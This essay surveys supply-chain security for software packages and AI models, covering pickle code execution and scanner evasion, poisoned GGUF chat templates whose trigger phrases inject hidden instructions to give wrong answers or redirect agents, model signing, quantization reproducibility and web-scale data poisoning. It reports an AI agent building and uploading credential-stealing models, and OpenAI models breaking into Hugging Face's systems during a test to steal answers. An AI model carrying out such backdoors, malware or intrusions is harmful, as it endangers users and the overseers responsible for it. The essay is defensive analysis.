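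Nobody could have detected this attack from a missing attestation, because LiteLLM's earlier releases had none either. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested both attacks against a rule that flags any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. The rule caught both of the Ultralytics releases that attackers had uploaded with the token, but none of the four malicious releases of LiteLLM and Telnyx, a second package hit in the same campaign.

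LiteLLM has since moved to trusted publishing. To check whether older releases were safe, its team compared 20 of them with their source code on GitHub, and all 20 matched.

### Adoption by late 2026

By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 PyPI projects were using trusted publishing, which accounted for over 20% of that year's file uploads (PyPI, 2025). How common attestations appear to be depends on which packages one counts. Solarin and colleagues found them or similar records on the latest release of only 2.0 to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro looked only at packages with regular releases, and found signed build provenance for 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. Registries contain many packages that nobody has updated in years, which probably explains most of the gap.

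Few installers check this evidence. Nesbitt (2026) found in an October survey, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, that npm users have to run a separate command to check provenance. Checking during installation was still an open request for pip and uv, the usual Python installers.

Some installers check signatures by default, including those for Nix packages, Haskell's Hackage and, on Windows and Linux, Microsoft's NuGet. But a registry's signature shows only that the file is the one the registry received. As Nesbitt notes, a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) argues more generally that signing's guarantees don't automatically carry over when software passes from one distributor to another.

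Even a user who runs the check by hand has to know which repository the package should come from. The standard tools for GitHub and PyPI attestations require the user to specify it, because a valid attestation from the attacker's own repository would otherwise pass. Nesbitt (2026) reports that PyPI added a Security tab to its project pages in November 2026, with warnings when a project's provenance changes or disappears.

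pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, can enforce the rule that Santos-Grueiro tested, but users have to turn it on. Some of its refusals are mistakes. It blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, and 14 of those failures came from a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. It also misses most attacks. Only 17.5% of the attacked npm packages in a set of public advisories had earlier evidence to compare with, and in the cases where the rule did work, most attackers could have got past it by attaching provenance from a repository of their own.

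Waiting before installing new releases did better. A strict rule against installing anything less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed from 12 attacks with stolen credentials. This delay, called a cooldown, needs no provenance, but it does need someone else to find the malware in the meantime. PyPI advises combining it with vulnerability scanning so that urgent fixes still get through.

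### When attackers take over the build

As maintainers give up long-lived tokens, attackers have more reason to attack the workflow. Nesbitt describes attacks in which malware inside a running GitHub workflow copied the short-lived credential from memory and used it to publish. One wave of these attacks, in May 2026, hit the TanStack packages. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had released through the projects' own trusted publishers, and pnpm's rule would have flagged none of these versions.

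Build provenance identifies the process that produced a file. Someone who knows the usual process can use it to spot a release made another way, and investigators can use it as a starting point. It offers no protection when the attacker controls the process, because a malicious package can then have an accurate record.

An independent rebuild can catch some of these cases. Solarin and colleagues used each registry's standard build commands instead of the projects' own workflows, so a poisoned cache like the one at Ultralytics wouldn't have affected their copy. Their results imply that a rebuild would match the published package for about three quarters of PyPI packages with attestations, compared with 32% of those without. Nearly all of that difference arose because projects that adopt attestations have more predictable builds. The recorded provenance itself added only 3.6 percentage points.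 Google's OSS Rebuild service already rebuilds popular packages and publishes the results, but a rebuild protects users only if it is finished before they install the release.

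## From 2021: model files that can run code

An independent rebuild needs source code, which model weights don't have. Although weights are only numbers, for years it was often unsafe to open a weight file, because the usual way of storing a model let the file run a program on the computer that loaded it. Trail of Bits drew attention to this in 2021 with Fickling, a tool that inspects such files and can also insert code into them.

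### Pickle

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving and loading objects, such as trained models. It stores instructions for rebuilding the object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used library for training and running models.

Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, explain what happens when someone loads such a file. A small interpreter inside Python works through the instructions in order. In simplified form:

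1. An instruction names a function from a Python library, and the interpreter imports it.
2. Further instructions supply the function's inputs, such as the size of a table of weights.
3. Another instruction calls the function, and the result becomes part of the model.

Pickle itself doesn't limit which functions a file can name. An attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands and supply a command as its input. The interpreter calls it just as it calls the function that builds a table. The file can also contain a complete, working model, so the user may notice nothing. On the hospital's server, the attacker's code would run with the permissions of whoever loaded the model, before anyone had asked the model a question.

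In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. A year later another company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models there that Hugging Face's scanner hadn't flagged. Both contained deliberately damaged pickle files. Python carries out each instruction in a pickle file as it reads it, so the malicious code at the start ran before Python reached the damage and stopped with an error.

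### Scanners and allow-lists

According to Pradhan and colleagues, Hugging Face uses five scanners. JFrog, Guardian and PickleScan look for dangerous code in model files, while ClamAV and VirusTotal look for known malware. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that every new version of a repository triggers a malware scan. A file with no result beside it may still be waiting to be scanned, or its scan may have failed.

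Cisco, which supplies the ClamAV engine, announced that it would scan every public file on Hugging Face. But *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites the site's documentation, which limits the virus scan to files under 2 GB. Under that limit, the scan would not cover the hospital's 35 GB model file.

Scanners for pickle files commonly check the functions a file names against a blocklist of dangerous ones. The list is never complete, because so many Python libraries contain some function that can be made to run code. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) found such functions in ordinary libraries, and attacks built on them got past even the best scanner 89% of the time. It also identified 22 ways that five AI frameworks load pickles, 19 of which the scanners missed entirely.

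An allow-list permits only functions that someone has approved. PyTorch's weights-only loader uses one and has been the default since version 2.6. It also rejects many harmless models. Pradhan and colleagues cite a test in which it rejected 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face because they used libraries that weren't on its list. Some suppliers, including Ultralytics, therefore require users to turn it off.

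Pradhan and colleagues compared these approaches by infecting 3,000 models, 1,000 with each of three attacks. The first attack called an obscure package from PyPI, the second called a script supplied with the model, and the third replaced a library on the allow-list with a doctored copy. The table shows how many models each tool flagged.

| Tool | Method | Obscure package (of 1,000) | Supplied script (of 1,000) | Replaced library (of 1,000) | False alarms (of 3,000 ordinary models) |
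|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Blocklist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Allow-list and code analysis | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| Weights-only loader | Allow-list | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches what it does | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

Fickling caught every malicious model, but it also flagged 94% of the ordinary ones, so its warnings are of little use. The blocklist scanners raised no false alarms, but this is less impressive because every ordinary model in the test had already passed Hugging Face's own scanners. ModelTracer did best overall, but it has to run the suspect file, which takes more computing power and should be done on an isolated machine. Malicious code can also stay inactive when it detects that it is being observed.

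The replaced library got past the weights-only loader because the loader checks a library's name but not whether the installed copy is genuine. The attack is less alarming than it looks from the numbers, though, because the hospital first has to install the attacker's package, and someone who can persuade it to do that can usually attack it without a model.

### Safetensors

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid storing instructions. A safetensors file contains the length of its header, then the header, then the weights. The header gives the name, number type, shape, and start and end position of each tensor (a table of numbers) in the model. It can also hold descriptive text.

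Suppose a file holds one 2-by-3 tensor, with two bytes for each number. The header gives its position as bytes 0 to 12 of the weight section, and the loader copies those 12 bytes into memory. The file names no functions for the loader to call. If the weight section had a thirteenth byte, the loader would reject the file. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that the tensors listed in the header must fill the file exactly.

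Loading a safetensors file therefore can't run an attacker's code unless the loader has a bug. The format also prevents anyone from appending a program after the weights, but it doesn't restrict their values. Converting an infected pickle to safetensors removes the code but keeps any backdoor in the weights. An attacker can even store a program in the weights, as EvilModel did in 2021 by changing their least significant bits. Such a program does nothing until other software extracts and runs it.

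The format also covers only the weight file. A model repository usually contains other files as well, and some of them can run code.

### Loader code in the repository

To use a set of weights, a program needs code for combining them. Hugging Face's transformers library contains this code for common model designs. For a new design, the model's author can put Python files in the repository, and the library will download and run them if the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` option. The option is off by default, and many organisations forbid their staff to turn it on.

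In 2026 Pluto Security showed that an attacker could get around this setting. The library copied every entry in a model's configuration file into its internal settings, including one that could contain the address of an add-on in another repository. If it did, the library downloaded the add-on and ran its Python code without the user's permission. Hugging Face had introduced the flaw in August 2025 and fixed it in March 2026.

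Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of affected versions over that period, but far fewer machines were at risk. The attack also required the user to load a malicious model and to have an optional package called kernels, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still made up around 23% of weekly installations. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another flaw, in which the configuration of an image-matching model called LightGlue could override the user's setting.

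Some attackers ask the user to run the code. In May 2026, HiddenLayer (2026) found a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, with a malicious loader script added. The copy had reached Hugging Face's list of trending repositories and had over 200,000 downloads. It did harm only if someone ran one of its scripts, which installed a program that stole passwords and other credentials.

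ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the case of a fake model, found by JFrog on 24 November 2026, whose files contained a credential stealer. The model's name suggested a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2. The stealer was in the loader code and in two pickle files, and the chat template contained another attempt to run code. Default settings in current versions of PyTorch and transformers block all of these routes, but some model servers run chat templates without restrictions.

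An AI agent had built and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the stealer on its own machine. The test sent the agent's keys and database password to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them. Five hours later the same account published a second malicious model that had no weights. The hub showed no warning because there was no pickle file to examine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no stolen data from real victims.

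### Poisoned chat templates

Most chat templates are written in Jinja2, a language that allows conditions and loops. In 2024 Patrick Peng reported that llama-cpp-python, software for running models locally, ran templates without restrictions, so a malicious one could run commands on the user's computer. The developers fixed this by running templates in a sandbox.

A sandbox doesn't stop a template from changing the text the model reads, because that is the template's normal function. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could do by changing that text alone. They used GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file and accounts for about 90% of the quantized models on Hugging Face. The attacker takes someone else's GGUF model, adds fewer than ten lines to the template and publishes the result without changing the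 weights.

The added lines look for a trigger phrase in the user's latest message. If T(m) is the text that the original template produces from a conversation m, the poisoned template produces:

> instruction + T(m), if the latest user message contains the trigger
>
> T(m), otherwise

The hidden instruction comes before any instructions from the operator, and models learn in training to give text in that position high priority. Without the trigger phrase, the two templates produce identical text, so a test must include the phrase to tell them apart.

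Fogel and colleagues tried this on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They tested each model with the original and the poisoned template, with and without the trigger, using 500 inputs for each combination. In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions.

With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 90% of the questions correctly on average. With the poisoned template and the trigger, that fell to 15%. The poisoned template or the trigger alone made little difference. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to be a doctor, when he had wanted him to be a priest.

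In another experiment, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address in answers. The models did so in 90% of triggered cases when the address was in plain view, 81% when it was in a part of the answer that a web page wouldn't display, and 67% when they had to encode it. The address never appeared unless both the poisoned template and the trigger were present.

The researchers also ran 3,868 agent tasks on two standard benchmarks, using models with 8 to 20 billion weights. On AgentDojo, which tests whether an attacker can redirect an agent, the poisoned template succeeded in 61% of triggered tasks with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, but in only 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B often kept to the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, but it rarely refused. The benchmarks' defences mostly had no effect because they filter input from users, web pages and tools, and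 the template adds its instruction elsewhere. On the other benchmark, one defence cut the template's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but with it on, the agent couldn't complete any ordinary tasks.

None of these models was close to the strongest available in 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to stronger models. Fogel and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often against models that followed instructions better, which suggests that stronger models could be more vulnerable. They didn't establish that following instructions better causes the higher success rate.

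The team uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, and they passed all of its scans. The scanners looked for dangerous code, but the template contained only ordinary template commands and a sentence of English. The team reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither had committed to a fix by the time the paper appeared.

But a template is short and readable, so checking one is much easier than checking weights. The hospital could compare the template in its quantized copy with the one the model's developer published, and have someone read any lines that differ. Many differences will be harmless, because repackagers often adapt templates for good reasons. A hub could manage the reading too, since the roughly 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates.

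### The Malspark scan

Attackers were using poisoned templates on Hugging Face by November 2026. Düzgün, who publishes as Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories there on 26 November. He found five malicious models, all GGUF files, from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

A GGUF file starts with a header and descriptive data, including the chat template, followed by a table of the tensors, some padding and the weights. Programs that run the model read only the parts that the header and table point to. Unlike safetensors loaders, they ignore anything after the last tensor, so an attacker can append a program there without changing how the model behaves.

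An account called Mir2k appended a Windows program to two model files. The program steals passwords and gives the attacker remote control of the computer. The account uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates made the models begin every reply with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. A check of the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, although the hidden program was already in the files.

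The other account, timdedid, published three models that targeted agents. When a user's message contained a very common English phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't obtain the script, so nobody has reported what it did.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that loading any of the five models was harmless in itself, and reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners flagged nothing. Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but his text explains that this is the number of downloads. The number of infected computers is unknown, because one person can download a model several times and many who downloaded one may never have run the command.

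Cornelißen found on 29 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. A copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama, which also distributes models. Its hash matched the malicious file's.

### How much a low count means

Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 655,000. But only 226,310 repositories contain GGUF files, according to Faisal (2026) in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, and among those the rate is about one in 45,000. Earlier scans found much higher rates. Pradhan and colleagues mention one that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000, and another that found 14 among 12,793. These scans used other methods on different sets of models, so the difference doesn't show that Hugging Face has become safer.

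Any such count depends on how many malicious files the scan misses. If Malspark's scan catches half of all poisoned GGUF files, the true number is probably around ten, and if it catches one in a hundred, around 500. Nobody has published the scan's detection rate. Researchers could measure it by planting known malicious files and counting how many the scanner finds, as Pradhan and colleagues did for pickle scanners. PickleScan found none of their 3,000 files, so a count of zero from PickleScan would give no information about how common attacks of that kind are.

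Düzgün's tool looks for suspicious templates and hidden bytes. Fogel and colleagues warn that an attacker who expects a template scanner can disguise the trigger, for example by encoding it. The tool also isn't designed to find backdoors in the weights. The scan covers a single day, and Hugging Face had already disabled JFrog's fake models by then.

Some attacks on model hubs don't involve a model file, so a count of malicious models would not include them. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes pages that lead visitors to malware elsewhere.

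The scan is still good evidence that undisguised poisoned templates were rare on Hugging Face in late November 2026. It is much weaker evidence about the risk to users, which also depends on how many people download each malicious model. The fake Privacy Filter was a single repository, but it had more than 80 times as many downloads as Malspark's five repositories combined.

Cornelißen advises teams to record the hash of a model they have checked, install that same file everywhere and check every new version. This would have protected anyone who had examined a Mir2k template before the account replaced it. It also helps if an intruder alters files on the hub, which became a more credible risk after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. But if the team missed the program hidden behind the weights in its first check, every later copy will still match the recorded hash.

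## From 2023: signing model weights

A recorded hash shows that a model hasn't changed since a team first downloaded it, but not that the first download was what the developer released. Showing that requires the developer's signature, and for years there was no common way to sign a model. Ecosyste.ms' *Model Transparency* dates the main signing project's code repository to August 2023. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the tool in April 2025 on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the signature format, OMS.

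### Signing and checking a release

Suppose a developer releases a model as a folder of weights, a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template. Signing and checking it takes five steps:

1. **Hash.** The tool computes a hash of every file. For extremely large files, CoSAI suggests hashing portions separately.
2. **List.** The tool writes a manifest, which gives each file's path and hash in a fixed format, so that the same folder always produces the same manifest.
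3. **Sign.** The developer signs the manifest with a long-lived key, a company certificate or Sigstore, which ties the signature to a login and records it in a public log.
4. **Store.** The manifest and the signature go into a small separate file beside the model. The model files stay as they were, so the method works with any format.
5. **Compare.** The recipient checks that the signature belongs to the expected signer, recomputes the hashes from the files on their own disk, and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

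CoSAI recommends running the check right after the download and ideally again just before loading the model into memory, since someone could alter the files in between.

As with package attestations, the recipient has to know beforehand whose signature to expect. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to require a signature from Granite.Preview@ibm.com.

The developer could instead sign each file separately, but then an attacker could mix files from different releases. Suppose version 1 of a model had a faulty chat template and version 2 fixed it. An attacker could put the old template next to the new weights, and both signatures would be valid. If each release has a single manifest, the mixed folder doesn't match the manifest for either version.

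A manifest also lists the files that should be in the folder, so a checker can reject an extra one, such as a loader script added later. IBM warns that users must not have added, removed or changed any files, and its check skips only two items, both belonging to the version-control program git. Because each file has its own hash, someone who needs only the safetensors version of a model can check only those files.

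### Who signs

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that these models have a "Signed" badge on the website, and that users can verify the signatures themselves with the open-source tool. In those instructions, users download NVIDIA's certificate from the same NGC service that supplies the model. An intruder who controlled the service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. Only users who already had the real certificate, or knew what it should contain, would notice.

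The example page in NVIDIA's article shows Meta's Llama 3.1. A valid signature on the model proves that NVIDIA published the files, but not that they are the ones Meta released, although NVIDIA would risk its reputation by publishing different ones.

IBM signs Granite models too, but still labels the feature experimental and warns that it may change.

Nobody seems to have published a measured share of signed models on the large hubs for 2025 or 2026. The closest figure is for signed commits, which show who changed a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found them in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Hugging Face didn't expose its users' public keys at the time, so people had to check these signatures through its website. This meant trusting Hugging Face to report the results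 honestly.

Checking model signatures is probably less widespread than signing models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) says that publishers do sign models, but that the check at download is still manual. One tool automates this check for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. It adds a verification step before a model server starts, but only for jobs an administrator has labelled. Red Hat includes the tool in one of its security products.

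### A quantized copy

The hospital from the first section runs a 35 GB quantized copy of a 140 GB model. Even if the model's developer had signed the original, the signature check would fail on the copy, because every file that the repackager converted has a new hash. The hospital therefore can't use the signature to tell an honest conversion from a malicious one.

The repackager could sign the copy, as CoSAI recommends for anyone who alters a model, but a dishonest repackager could also sign a copy that contains a backdoor. To verify that the copy was made from the original, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same file, as with a reproducible build.

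Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion to GGUF. They excluded two repositories that had no weight file, and none of the remaining 198 recorded everything needed. By comparison, Debian's continuous tests reproduce over 96% of its packages.

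The result is less damning than it sounds, because GGUF has no field for the build environment (the compiler, its settings and the type of processor), so no file could have passed on its own. Repackagers could have given these details on the model's web page, but none gave them all, and only 19 pages named the release of the conversion program. Under a looser standard that ignored the build environment, 148 repositories passed.

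The build environment affects the result because of the way these files store numbers. The conversion program divides the weights into small blocks, gives each block a scale, and stores each weight as a short code. The weight's value is roughly the code times the scale, so with a scale of 0.02, code 5 stands for about 0.10. The program searches for the scale that loses the least accuracy, which involves a lot of rounding. Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. A tiny difference can make the search choose a different scale, which changes the stored bytes even without tampering.

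Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce the files in four of the repositories. Using only the information on the web pages, they reproduced none of the main 4-bit files. They then supplied two missing details: whether the compiler merged operations and, for some models, how precisely to store each part of the model. With these details, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor, and five of eight on an Arm processor. They had to use the repackager's calibration file, which records how much each weight matters on sample text, because the one they recomputed was different.

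So the main obstacle is missing records, which repackagers could supply. They could also turn off the merging of operations. Doing so produced identical files on all the platforms Liu and Tsai tested and raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 0.06%.

Accepting a copy that nearly matches would be easier, but an attacker could exploit the tolerance. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to up to 0.2% of the weights, or 140 million weights in a model with 70 billion, could be indistinguishable from the differences that honest builds produce. Their statistical test also failed to detect a targeted change to the part of the model that represents words.

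Liu and Tsai therefore propose that repackagers sign a manifest of the conversion's inputs, including the original weights, the settings and the calibration file, so that anyone can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. This would catch a repackager who inserted a backdoor during the conversion, but not someone who designed the full-precision weights to turn harmful once quantized, because an honest conversion would reproduce the harmful file exactly. Without such records, the hospital could download a signed original and quantize it itself, on a rented machine if necessary.

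### An adapter from another author

An adapter does not change the base model's files, so the base model's signature stays valid. The adapter needs its own signature from the company that trained it. If the hospital checks both signatures, it knows that both sets of files are the ones their makers released, but neither signature covers the combined model that writes the discharge letters.

CoSAI's answer is signature chaining, in which the signed record for a derived model also identifies the model it came from. The adapter's author could state the hash of the base model used in training. The hospital could then check whether it was loading the adapter onto that model or another version, such as a quantized copy. CoSAI places chaining at the second of three maturity levels, above basic signing, and warns that a chain breaks where an upstream supplier hasn't provided the records it needs.

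If the author instead merges the adapter into the base model, the merged weights have new hashes, so the base developer's signature cannot be used to verify them.

### A changed template and partial signing

If an outsider changes the chat template after the developer has signed the whole folder, the signature check fails. The same is true of a GGUF file, in which the template and the weights share one hash. But signing doesn't prevent the signer from adding a malicious template. The Mir2k account on Hugging Face replaced its own clean templates with malicious ones, and it could have signed both versions.

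An operator may also have a good reason to edit a template, but any edit makes the signature check fail, just as an attacker's would. The operator can then sign the edited folder for internal use. Leaving the template out of the check would let an attacker change it undetected.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, looked at what happens when a signature covers only part of a release. In their attack, a malicious developer takes a genuine model and leaves its weights untouched. The developer alters the wrapper, a script that prepares the prompt and formats the answer, and a settings file that comes with it. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the settings file contains two hashes. When someone uses the model, the wrapper computes

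> C₁ = (keyed hash of the marker matches the first stored hash)
>
> C₂ = (hash of the wrapper's own text matches the second stored hash)

and changes the model's answer only if both are true. Someone who reads the settings file sees two meaningless strings, and the wrapper does nothing unusual without them.

The experiment used harmless changes, mainly a visible banner added to the answer. On the five models in the main test, the banner got through in 91 to 100% of cases. It still got through in 75 to 82% of cases when a signature covered the weights but not the wrapper or the settings. The drop is odd because the attack doesn't touch any signed file. Arif and colleagues attribute such variation to how outputs were displayed, parsed or filtered, and I wouldn't read the drop as protection from the signature.

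Arif and colleagues argue that signing the whole release stops the attack if the system also verifies the whole release when it runs the model. They base this on how signatures work and didn't measure it. The argument is sound as long as the user accepts only the original developer's signature, since the attacker can sign the altered release too. Arif and colleagues also say that publishers rarely sign whole releases on open hubs, but they don't give a count.

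The attack is less practical than the success rates suggest, because C₁ depends on a secret key that isn't in the published files, and the attacker has to get that key into the victim's system separately. A simpler malicious wrapper wouldn't need a key. It would be easier to spot, but a partial signature wouldn't detect it either.

### A deleted account name

Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its account name and model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that after an owner deleted an account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a different model under the old address.

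Suppose the company that made the hospital's adapter is sold. It transfers its models to the buyer's account and deletes its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the hospital's software keeps working and nobody updates it. If a stranger then registers the old account name and uploads a model under the adapter's name, the redirect stops and the hospital gets the stranger's file the next time it downloads the adapter. If the company had deleted its models without transferring them, the hospital's downloads would have failed until the stranger uploaded the replacement, which might have prompted someone to investigate.

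Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on two cloud services that offered models from Hugging Face. On both Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, they found models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of these account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their computer. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines' environments, though on Vertex AI this was a container with limited reach. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose accounts have disappeared and blocks their deployment. They also found account names that could be reused in the code of thousands of open-source projects.

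A signature would expose the switch if the original company had signed its adapter and the hospital required that company's signature. The stranger could sign the replacement, but not as the company. A recorded hash would also expose the switch, without the company's cooperation. Neither helps a program that identifies the model only by name. Signatures also depend on nobody else being able to take over the signer's identity. If that identity is an e-mail address at a web domain the company later gives up, whoever registers the domain next may be able to sign under the old address.

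### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and then reached several internal clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that the intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Could the intruder also have altered the models that people download?

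Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (applications that the hub hosts). It was more definite about its own container images and software packages, which it had "verified clean". The difference in wording may not be deliberate, but finding no sign of tampering is a weaker result than comparing each file with a known good copy.

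On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability. By OpenAI's account, the models were looking for the solutions to the test. That gives some support to Hugging Face's statement, since models trying to steal answers had no obvious reason to alter other people's weights.

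Fortune (2026) described a 23-page report that Hugging Face published in late July. OpenAI said that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were checking its understanding of what the models had done on both companies' networks. OpenAI's updates of 28 and 29 July mention no altered public models.

I think the public models were probably untouched. But an ordinary user has to trust Hugging Face and the investigators on this, because only they can see the hub's records. The hash on a model's page isn't independent evidence, because it also comes from the hub.

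If a publisher had signed its model, users who downloaded it that weekend could check it themselves by recomputing the hashes and comparing them with the signed manifest. An intruder with complete control of the hub couldn't sign an altered manifest if the publisher kept the key elsewhere. For unsigned models, the publisher could compare the hub's files with its own copies, and users could check the files against a hash if they had recorded one before the intrusion.

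CoSAI goes further and says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model. That is true only if the publisher signs and the user refuses anything unsigned. As long as most users accept unsigned models, an intruder can replace the model and delete its signature. The hub could also serve an old release with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid, because a signed list of hashes doesn't show which release is the latest. The Update Framework dealt with this for ordinary software with version numbers and expiry dates.

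Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* suggests that hubs could verify signatures at upload, sign models that arrive unsigned, and display the result. Users could then check the signatures themselves or rely on the hub's result. This would be convenient, and a hub's signature would protect against tampering after the model left the hub. But if an intruder broke into the hub, users could not rely on its signatures without knowing whether the intruder had also been able to sign models.

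### A genuine model can still be harmful

Supporters of signing also cite benefits beyond protection against intrusions. Maruseac and colleagues argue that it lets a project confirm which model it is building on and helps investigators trace a problem afterwards. Sigstore's announcement says its public log prevents a rogue insider from releasing a model in the company's name, but the log only makes the release visible, and someone has to monitor it. CoSAI expects that once users can reliably identify publishers, they will favour those with good security practices.

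The usual objection is that signing doesn't make a model safe, just as a valid signature didn't make Exploder harmless. CoSAI concedes that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and leaves those to testing and to signed claims about the model's properties.

I find the case for signing convincing for the narrower purpose of detecting a substituted or altered release. Signing takes a publisher little effort, and after a break-in at a hub it would let users check whether their copy is the one the publisher released, which they otherwise can't do. The objection is a good reason not to treat a "Signed" badge as a safety rating, but publishers still have reason to sign, because any later test of a model is of little use to someone who can't tell whether they have the model that was tested.

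The harder problem is that a developer may unknowingly sign compromised weights. Sharif points out, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that signing stored model files doesn't verify where the training data came from. If someone had poisoned that data, an honest developer would sign the resulting weights, and every copy would pass the signature check.

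## From 2023: checking training data

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could insert anything into the very large datasets that developers use. They found two ways to do this, one for datasets that consist of web addresses and one for Wikipedia.

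### Datasets that are lists of addresses

LAION-400M, a dataset for training image models, is a list of about 400 million web addresses, each with a caption. It contains no images, so anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures from the original websites. Maintainers publish lists rather than images because of copyright, privacy and storage. The pictures behind LAION-5B, a larger list from the same organisation, would fill several hundred terabytes.

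The list stays the same after publication, but the owner of a website can change what an address returns. Anyone can also buy a domain name once its registration lapses. In the first attack, called split-view poisoning, the attacker buys lapsed domains that appear in the list and puts new pictures at the old addresses, so people who download the dataset later get different pictures from the ones its compilers saw.

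Carlini and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. To test whether so small a share could affect a model, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy and trained a model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. They also bought a few lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

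The second attack, frontrunning, needs only a few minutes of control. Developers who train on Wikipedia use the snapshots it publishes twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but if the snapshot process copies the article first, the vandalism stays in that snapshot for good. The process was so regular that the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, mostly to within half an hour. They estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. The estimate leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans, so a real attacker would achieve much less, but poisoning attacks often need far less than 6.5%.

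### What hashes fix and what they break

A dataset's maintainer can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing the SHA-256 hash of each picture as collected. The download program then discards any picture whose hash differs. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, who then added hashes to six of the datasets. The researchers also added the check as an option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

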